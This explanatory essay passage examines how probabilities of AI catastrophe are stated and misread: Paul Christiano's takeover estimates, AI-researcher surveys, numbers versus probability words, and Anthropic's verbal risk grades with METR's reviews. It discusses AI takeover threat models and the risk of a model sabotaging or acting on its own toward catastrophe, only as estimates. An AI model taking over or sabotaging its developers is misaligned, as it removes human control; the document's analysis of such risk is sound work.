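Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, ran into all of these problems in 2023. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* has him at 10 to 20%. But Futurism reported that he had told a podcast there might be a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. After seeing people misinterpret his numbers from a podcast, he published a list of separate probabilities for differently worded outcomes. These are the main ones:

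| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| AI takes over, including AI that other AI builds | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

"Powerful" AI meant AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the 46% as Christiano's p(doom), but roughly half of it comes from futures in which AI never takes over, which would include one where a dictator uses obedient AI to ruin the future for good. So the question Herd and his questioner were discussing, whether power ends up in trustworthy hands, affects the 46% much more than the 22%.

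Small differences in wording could mislead even people who had the whole list. Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. A reader pointed out that more than half of takeovers might still kill most people, because the 11% counted only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% had no time limit. Christiano replied that he expected almost all takeovers to happen within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish estimates with and without the limit.

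Another reader compared Christiano with Vitalik Buterin, whose interview had made Herd less hopeful about trustworthy hands. Buterin had put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so early extinction made up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). Christiano's p(doom) was 46%, and the death of most people within ten years of powerful AI accounted for at most 20 percentage points of it, or about 43%. The reader's p(doom) was 60%, but the reader put extinction by 2050 at only 10%. The reader and Buterin therefore almost agree about whether AI will kill everyone by 2050, even though their p(doom)s are very far apart.

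Christiano's estimates already allowed for attempts to prevent a disaster. When a commenter asked about a world where nobody made such attempts, he put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50%, up from 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, even in the distant future, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90% likely. But he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, since companies will try to stop their products from misbehaving whether or not they are worried about a takeover.

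He also asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The difference between 20% and 22% in the table is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between 15% and 46% probably is.

### "A high risk" in November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was speaking for himself, though he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, two months earlier. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military (transcript in Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).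 He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill many people, but one that killed nobody would still count.

Christiano specified the outcome and the deadline but declined to give a number for "high", because he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base one on. He said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, since people won't build it that way, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies.

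Two months earlier, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated September 9, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Such a loss of control is close to a takeover. A steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years, so he expected the risk to rise.

His 15% estimate covered a takeover in the next three years, while his 22% estimate from 2023 covered a takeover at any time, so we can't conclude from the lower number that he had become less worried. In November he said that much of the risk lies beyond those three years, so his estimate without a deadline must have been well above 15%.

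On a podcast published on November 16, Christiano said that the chance of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this comparison into an estimate. On the log-odds scale, anything above about 3.2% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so even his September figure of 4% would fit that description. But his estimate had probably risen since September. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said in his second lecture that in two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds.

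The best guess is therefore that "high risk" meant somewhat more than 15% over three years. That is a high probability for the end of human control, but well below the 40 to 50% that people in Berry and colleagues' experiment took the phrase to mean.

Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, compared this with heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States. Heart disease accounts for about a fifth of American deaths, so by a rough calculation an AI accident would become a person's most likely cause of death once the chance of dying from AI passed about 17%, which is far below one half.

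Retellings distorted the coin-flip estimate most. Christiano had offered it as roughly the worst case. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, began by writing that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so, though he quoted the condition about speed further down. He also quoted Christiano as giving "maybe 20 percent" for a year in which misalignment disrupts ordinary life, but that figure included collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept a condition on the 50%, but changed it from a race at full speed to AI companies failing to take proactive steps, which sounds much more like the normal course of events.

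Sympathetic people also dropped the condition from Christiano's estimate. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for 80,000 Hours, first said that the risk was perhaps as high as 50% without significant extra precautions. A few lines later he wrote of driving it "down from 50%", as if Christiano had put the current risk at 50%.

Some outlets were more careful. Infobae included the definition of a takeover, the condition on the coin flip and the September figures. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also explained what Christiano meant by a takeover. It quoted him as seeing material risk within "six to 18 months". He had said six to 12 months the night before, so some of the variation in the reported timelines came from Christiano himself.

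Christiano's November figures are also hard to combine. Constantin reports that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. That figure assumed that the industry doesn't slow down, whereas the 10% seems to be his estimate for the world as he expects it to go. If he expects some slowing, the chance of superintelligence within a year is below a third. Dividing the 10% by a third, which gives about 30%, would then understate how likely superintelligence would be to take over if it arrived.

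### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked different groups differently worded questions. The most general version, given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), was how likely future advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The other two versions added a cause or a deadline.

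| Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers who read the narrower question gave higher answers, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Their median was 10% rather than 5%, but this may overstate the difference. People favor round numbers, so many probably answered exactly 5% or 10%, and a small shift in answers can then move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only about three points.

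A few high estimates can also raise the mean well above the median. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Using the same 1,321 answers, a writer who wants to calm readers can report that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, and one who wants to alarm them can report that AI researchers put it at 16% on average.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, would be if people develop AI that can outperform them at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% gave this at least a 10% chance. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share who gave an outcome this bad at least a 10% chance was as high as 51.4%, depending on the question. Someone citing the survey could therefore describe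 that share as either "a minority" or "most" researchers.

In March 2026 Kestin and Soares asked people the general question at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, but added the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". The median answer before the talk was 40 to 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The added assumption probably raised it, but we can't tell by how much because other things differed too. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI killing everyone, AI had improved a great deal since 2023, and people picked from ranges with labels such as "unlikely" and "roughly a coin flip" instead of writing their own number.

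Wording can have a far larger effect on people who haven't thought about the subject. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

### Own impressions and adjusted estimates

Two people can estimate the probability of the same catastrophe, with the same deadline and conditions, and still report different kinds of belief. One may report their own impression, based only on the evidence and arguments they have examined, while the other reports an adjusted estimate that also takes into account what other informed people think. Someone whose own impression is 60%, but who knows that many sensible people say 5%, might adjust to 25%.

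*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum*, from the month before, gives it as 10 to 20%. Hinton has indicated that he personally thinks the risk is above 50%, but that he often gives a lower figure because other people think it is smaller, which may explain the difference.

The adjusted estimate is usually the better one to act on, since other people may have noticed something we missed. It is worse for finding out what a group thinks, because it counts some opinions more than once. Suppose Ann's own impression is 50%, and Ben's and Carol's are 10% each. The average is about 23%. Now suppose that Ben and Carol hear Ann's view and each move halfway towards it, to 30%, while Ann stays where she is. A newcomer who asks all three and averages the answers gets:

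(50% + 30% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 37%

The average has risen by 13 points, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Ann's opinion now has two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third, because it also makes up half of Ben's estimate and half of Carol's. The three also seem to agree more than they did, which may make the newcomer too confident in the 37%. If the newcomer then moves towards 37% and tells a fifth person, Ann's opinion gets counted again.

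Something similar may have happened at Harvard. After hearing Soares speak, 29 of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match gave a higher estimate, and the median rose to the 60 to 80% range. The percentages don't show why those 29 people changed their answers. If they were persuaded by arguments they could assess, their new estimates are still their own impressions, though no longer independent of each other. If they simply trusted Soares, adding their answers to his would count his opinion up to 30 times.

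The usual name for an adjusted estimate, "all things considered", is ambiguous. It can mean that someone has averaged their view with other people's, or that their estimate accounts for efforts to prevent a disaster. Christiano used the phrase in September 2026 for his 4% and 15%. When he used it in 2023, he explained that his estimates took into account that people will try to prevent a disaster, and in his lecture he again used it alongside "realistic policy responses". His 15% therefore accounts for prevention, but it is unclear whether it also accounts for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

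Forecasts of other people's opinions can also be mistaken for estimates of the event. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report, had to be corrected for this reason. Panelists had been asked what share of the panel would later choose a given answer, and the report presented their replies as the probability that the answer was true. The two can differ a lot. A panelist who gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance, and expects everyone to recognize it if it comes, should think the share who later report it will be close to either 100% or zero, and would give zero as the single most likely share.

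## Whether to state estimates in numbers or in words

If Herd had written "60%" instead of "decent odds", the questioner would hardly have reported it as "70%". Even so, many people prefer words for estimates like this, and some think giving a number for an unprecedented catastrophe is worse than giving none.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, cite several studies in which people on average preferred to give estimates in words but to receive them in numbers. Words come more easily to the person giving the estimate, and a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong. Dhami and Mandel (2022) add that recipients prefer precise numbers when they have an important decision to make.

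### How much precision forecasters can use

Numbers are only worth using if people can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubted that they can. He thought an analyst who says seven in ten rather than six in ten is only expressing more conviction, and is back to relying on gut feeling.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament that US intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions asked, for example, whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Their main measure of accuracy was the Brier score:

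Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

Friedman and colleagues then rounded the forecasts, as if the forecasters could use only a few words, and scored them again. With three levels, such as low, moderate and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%, the middle of the top third. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

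| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 22.1% | 141.7% |
| Three levels | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal levels | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Seven levels of the official US vocabulary | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Rounding to two levels, roughly what an analyst does by writing only "we judge that", loses a lot of information. Rounding to the seven official levels loses very little for most forecasters. So the results are a strong argument against vague language but a rather weak one against a good seven-step vocabulary.

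The percentages for superforecasters look so large partly because their scores were very low to begin with. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal levels, raises the score to about 0.005, which is 13 times worse but still excellent. Superforecasters lost accuracy in all seven parts of the scale, though, so extreme forecasts don't explain the whole effect.

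The method also underestimates the loss from using words, because it assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean exactly the midpoint of its range on the official scale. Real readers disagree about what "likely" means.

The average superforecaster could use about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. By that measure, "23%" is more precise than even a very good forecaster can usually justify, although Friedman and colleagues deliberately chose a conservative test. Practice and a single hour of training predicted how many levels a person could use, while education and numeracy hardly did. This suggests that Kent's "poets" could learn to use numbers if they wanted to.

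The implications for AI are less clear. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, and every question had a clear answer. Christiano's long-range estimates, by contrast, could double from one day to the next, so three or four words could convey all the information in them. Numbers are more useful for catastrophes that someone considers very improbable, because "unlikely" covers both one in ten and one in 10,000. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

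### Keeping score and doing arithmetic

If a forecaster calls an event "likely" and it doesn't happen, nobody can tell how large the mistake was, because the forecaster may have meant 55% or 85%. Percentages are easier to check, because about 70% of the events that someone gives a 70% chance should happen.

This works only for people who make many forecasts. Who first controls very powerful AI will be settled only once, so the outcome will be little evidence of whether 60% was a good estimate. But Herd and the questioner could both forecast nearer events, such as new laws on military AI, and learn whose judgment has been better so far.

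Numbers also make it easier to combine estimates. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (2021), Mandel, Dhami and colleagues ran four experiments in which 783 people, some of them intelligence analysts, averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Participants were more accurate and more consistent with exact numbers than with words, even after accounting for calculator use. People who got exact numbers were also more likely to calculate and less likely to guess. In the fourth experiment, participants did no better with ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" than with words.

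Many arguments about AI, like Herd's, are chains of steps whose probabilities have to be multiplied. Suppose a plan has four steps, each "likely" to succeed if the earlier ones do. If "likely" means 75%, the plan's chance of success is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If "likely" can mean anything from 60% to 90%, the plan's chance could be from 13% to 66%.

Stating estimates in numbers doesn't make people consistent, however. In an experiment in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, people estimated the chances of two events and of both happening together. Their answers broke the rules of probability in 68% of cases when they used numbers, compared with 34% when they used words. Part of the reason is that a verbal scale has fewer steps, so small inconsistencies don't show. People tended to average the two chances. Someone who gave one event 80% and another 40% might put the chance of both at about 60%.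 That is impossible, since both can't be more likely than the second event alone, but when the estimates are in numbers, other people can at least point out the mistake.

### Whether anyone can put a number on AI catastrophe

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, defended numerical probability estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He thinks of percentages as a larger and clearer set of words. A space agency may act very differently on a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than on a 25% chance, but an expert could call both "unlikely". Saying "5%" doesn't imply any more research than saying "unlikely".

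Many people feel that giving a probability as a number implies having strong evidence for it. Alexander replied with an example of three coins. One is fair, and one has a bias in an unknown direction. The third may actually be some unknown process whose results somebody has secretly labeled heads and tails. The chance of heads is 50% in every case, though we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. For Alexander, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, so people have to ask separately how much evidence is behind it.

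He also wrote that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He argued that if this sounds absurd, it is because we do know relevant things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The hosts of a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), answered each of his arguments and objected especially to the 50%. The rule does seem fragile, because its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing but distinguishes "AI kills everyone", "AI takes over and spares people" and "neither" would by the same reasoning give each a third. But Alexander doesn't need the rule, since nobody is that ignorant about AI.

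A few months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raised a more practical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, but they oppose governments acting on estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning open releases of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and they think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

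Insurers estimate a driver's risk of a car accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no such class. People have tried to use animal extinctions, industrial accidents and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn from these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers using deaths that AI has already caused. A trend based on so few deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the AI people are worried about.

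Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a standard reply: every event is unique in some respects, so whether it has precedents depends on how one defines its reference class. A Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but it could also have been classed as a failed negotiation, of which there are many examples. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI is far more unusual than anything in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

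A theory can also justify a probability. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has an equally reliable model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

That leaves expert judgment, and experts disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. After that, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

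Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' track records to tell whether they habitually exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, and the other does the same except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to get a reliably better Brier score, and a hundred million on another common scoring rule.

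These figures are too pessimistic because they are based on two forecasters predicting different events, so luck obscures the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of these would be about events below 1%, where their answers differ. A tournament of only rare events could therefore reveal the habit. If someone gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and the true chances are one in a million, probably none will happen, whereas the forecasts imply about five. The remaining problem is the reference class, since skill at forecasting rare storms or coups may not carry over to superintelligence.

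Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that giving a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment to the cause. They add that people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would raise the average estimate in those fields. This is plausible, but they don't measure how large the effect is. People can also show commitment just as well without a number, by saying "we're all going to die".

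Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about false rigor is harder to dismiss. Experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which politicians then reduce to vague feelings again. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

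One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, and recommends policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates. But someone has to decide how wide the range should be, and that requires a judgment about probability. A policy that is sensible if the risk is 0.01% may be far too weak if it is 10%.

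Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping the numbers but using more of them. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. We can give three different figures for a star coming up:

- Belief, the share of sides that we know have a star: 1/6
- Plausibility, the share of sides that could have one: 4/6
- Probability, if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones: 1/3

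The gap between belief and plausibility measures our ignorance. Lohn points out that an expert who says "25%" might have solid evidence on both sides, or might be 0.1% certain of a catastrophe, 0.3% certain there won't be one, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%.

It would help to know which of these experts is speaking, because the ignorant one should change their mind much more easily. But a government can't do much with being told that the risk is between 0.1% and 99.7%. It still has to decide how seriously to take the risk, and the new figures are as subjective as the old one. Lohn also wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, which is probably the useful part of the proposal. Alexander also wants people to ask questions.

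None of this gives Herd a reason to use words instead of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts outside public policy, and if Herd had too little evidence to say "60%", he also had too little to say "decent odds".

### How people misread numbers

Someone who says "50%" may have weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or may have no idea. Mandel and Irwin found many answers that look like the second kind. They told participants that an intelligence analyst considered an outcome "likely" or "unlikely", and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. Among those who saw only the word, 23% answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw a numerical range instead. About 11% gave roughly 50% for their best, lowest and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people couldn't translate the word into a number.

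The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The analyst forecast that half of a group of civilians would survive, or that half would die, and people who saw no other figure in the sentence could easily copy "half". Still, the ambiguity affects Herd's own p(doom) "in the 50% range". His profile doesn't show whether he balanced strong arguments against each other or was mostly expressing uncertainty.

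People also draw the wrong lesson when an improbable event happens. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning the 2016 election, and many people concluded from his victory that the model had been wrong. In 2020 YouGov asked Britons about a similar, nonpolitical case, in which a sports analytics firm predicts a tennis match and the less favored player wins, and whether this meant the firm's model was wrong.

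| Winner's predicted chance | Model was wrong | Model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 21% | 42% |
| 29% | 34% | 29% |
| 1% | 49% | 18% |

The rest didn't know. Some of those who blamed the model were reasoning well. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the model is badly flawed, and that when a flawed model gives players a 1% chance, they actually win 20% of the time. After such a player wins, the odds that the model is flawed are (0.10 × 0.20) to (0.90 × 0.01), or a probability of 69%. For the player at 29%, if a flawed model's 29% really means 50%, the same calculation gives only 16%. So one surprise is good evidence against a forecast of 1% but poor evidence against a forecast of 29%. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe doesn't happen, that will barely count against someone who gave it a 15% chance.

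In the same survey, half of the respondents described an event with a 50% chance as "likely", and only 17% called it "unlikely".

The choice between words and numbers can also affect a forecaster's credibility. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that when an event given a low probability happened, forecasters who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. When the event didn't happen, those who had used words were more credible. For high probabilities the format made no difference. The paper also found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. Words may therefore be better for urging action, while numbers are better for comparing estimates.

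### Official vocabularies and numbers in brackets

Many organizations have tried to get the benefits of both words and numbers by assigning numerical ranges to their probability words, as Kent did in the 1950s. US intelligence agencies use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. NATO has its own scale, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

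| Scale | Unlikely | Likely | Very likely or highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | 20–45% | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% | Over 90% |
| IPCC | Under 33% | Over 66% | Over 90% |

American intelligence analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", while NATO and climate scientists call it only "likely". The IPCC's categories also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", which readers often don't realize. The British yardstick includes "realistic possibility", one of the phrases on which people disagree most. Mandel and Irwin warn that an official scale can entrench the worst choices of words in this way.

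A definition helps only the readers who look at it. Wintle and colleagues gave their 924 participants eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. Some participants saw only the words. Others could click a link to the ICD 203 table, could hover over the phrase to see its range, or saw the range in brackets after it. Everyone gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant.

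Wintle and colleagues measured how far each person's range agreed with the official one:

agreement = part that both ranges share / span from the lowest to the highest point of either

If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the agreement is 53%.

| Format | Average agreement | Best estimates inside the official range |
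|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made much difference. Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it, and those who did so used it for about two of the eight statements. David Budescu and his colleagues had already found that brackets worked better in statements from IPCC reports, and later confirmed this with samples from 24 countries.

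The 66% and 32% measure how closely readers' ranges matched the official ones, not shares of people, and they understate how well readers understood the terms. Someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45 to 55%, when the official range is 40 to 60%, scores only 50%, even though their whole range falls inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin re-analyzed the data with a measure that gives such a person a score of 100%. Agreement rose in all four groups, but brackets still had an advantage.

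Wintle and colleagues had no group that saw numbers without words, so their experiment can't show whether putting words before the bracketed numbers helps. Mandel and Irwin tested this on 1,202 people from Canada and the United States, using NATO's scale. Participants first saw the scale, or a version without the numbers, and then read a single forecast. The forecast used "likely" or "unlikely" alone, the word with its numerical range, or the range alone.

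With words alone, 40% of best estimates fell inside the official range. With the range alone, 69% did, and adding the word to the range made no difference. People who saw only a word barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". The median answer for both was about 50%, even though they had looked at the scale moments before. That is much worse than in the surveys of probability words, where most people put "likely" at around 70%. The many answers of exactly 50% explain part of the difference. Numbers didn't prevent inattention either, since three in ten people who read "60% – 90%" or "10% – 40%" still gave a best estimate outside that range.

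In some settings, adding words to numbers may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues (2016) on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risk when they read that a side effect affected "up to 1 in 10" patients, and overestimated it far more when the word "common" was added. The order can matter too, and whichever part comes first seems to count most. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people who read "unlikely [20% chance]" tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what was possible, much as if they had read only "unlikely", but people who read "20% chance [unlikely]" did not.

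Readers can also misread a range in brackets. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, but a reader could easily take it as the analyst's uncertainty about this event, when the analyst may be quite confident of 85%. If writers dropped the word, they could use a range such as "80 to 90%" to show how firm the estimate is. But people who have to multiply several estimates will still want single numbers, because ranges helped so little in the arithmetic experiments.

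From 2004 to 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit used a simpler compromise, putting a single figure after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think they had calculated the numbers scientifically. They got used to it, and the head of the unit found that people paid more attention to the estimates. Herd could have done the same by writing "decent odds, maybe 60%", since the "maybe" would have guarded against false precision better than leaving the number out.

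### Verbal grades in AI developers' risk reports

AI developers now publish estimates of AI risk, often in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a "very low but not negligible" overall risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic had used the same phrase, "very low", for earlier models in 2025. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says Anthropic meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. This explains one verbal grade with another. Readers learn that "very low" is less than "significant", but not whether it means one in 100 or one in 100,000.

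The difference between 1% and one in 100,000 matters more here than in most uses of "very low". A 1% chance that a train is late is very low, but a 1% chance that a product contributes to a catastrophe would be alarming, particularly if the company releases several such products a year. If the risks were independent, ten models at 1% each would carry a combined risk of almost 10%, compared with about one in 10,000 for ten models at one in 100,000 each.

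In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, so its agreement is some evidence for that assessment. But Kent's colleagues had also agreed on a phrase without agreeing on the odds. Anthropic and METR could both have used this phrase even if Anthropic meant 1% and METR meant 0.01%.

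METR also thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A single grade leaves out such reservations. Two reviewers can both write "very low" when one has good evidence of safety and the other has only seen no evidence of danger. Lohn wants analysts to distinguish between these cases.

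METR made a similar point in May about another report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development was also "very low". In its review, METR accepted that rating but did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Replacing "very low" with "0.1%" would not have strengthened the evidence, but readers would have known what the evidence was supposed to establish and could more easily have judged how far short it fell.

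Verbal grades are also hard to compare over time. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By Mosteller and Youtz's rule of thumb, dropping "very" would mean the risk had doubled. But the change could just as well reflect a tenfold increase, or a small one that happened to cross the boundary between grades.

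The same article reports that the risk from automated research stayed at "low", though with less confidence than before, because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. METR had described the February grade as "very low". Either the grade rose and the author missed it, or the author saw no difference worth mentioning between the two terms. A writer would be unlikely to confuse 0.1% with 1%.

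The definition of the event can also change between reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noticed that the August report described its risk thresholds in more detail than before. He thought the new wording on automated research was harder to parse but acceptable. The threshold for novel biological weapons had become narrower, since it now considered only whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise" and left out other ways a model could help develop them. After a change like this, a grade can stay the same while the risk people were originally worried about goes up.

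Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for avoiding exact figures, because it has no better reference class than anyone else. It could still give an upper limit, such as "we think the chance is below one in 1,000 over the next year", and name the test results that would make it raise the limit. A limit claims less precision than a single figure, and METR could say whether it agreed with the limit or only with the verbal estimate.

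## How to tell whether two estimates really disagree

Even when estimates are stated in numbers, it can be unclear whether people disagree, because the numbers may be about different events. It helps to check that two estimates are about the same event before measuring the gap between them.

### Banning the disputed word

A dispute is merely verbal if it arises only because the parties use a word differently. In William James's example, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People can agree about where the man and the squirrel went and still disagree about whether he went round the squirrel. He did if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faced him the whole time.

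The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test that doesn't require anyone to define the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a claim they still disagree about. The claim has to be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that if they agreed about it, they would also agree about the original sentence. If they find one, they disagree at least partly about the world, and if they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, astronomers who stop using the word "planet" will find little left to dispute about Pluto except how to use the word.

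Suppose Herd and the questioner stop using "good", "decent", "fair" and "reasonable" to describe the odds. If both then say "about 60%" and have nothing left to argue about, Herd guessed right and the dispute was verbal. If Herd says 60% and the questioner says 35%, they really disagree about the probability. They might also both say 60% but disagree about whether that is high enough to justify racing for AGI. That would be a real disagreement about what to do, which they had confused with one about probability by using the word "good".

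Herd and the questioner might also agree on 60% for different reasons. The questioner doubted that the West's history was good evidence for centralized power. If a historian discredited that history, Herd's estimate should fall while the questioner's should hardly change, and they would no longer agree.

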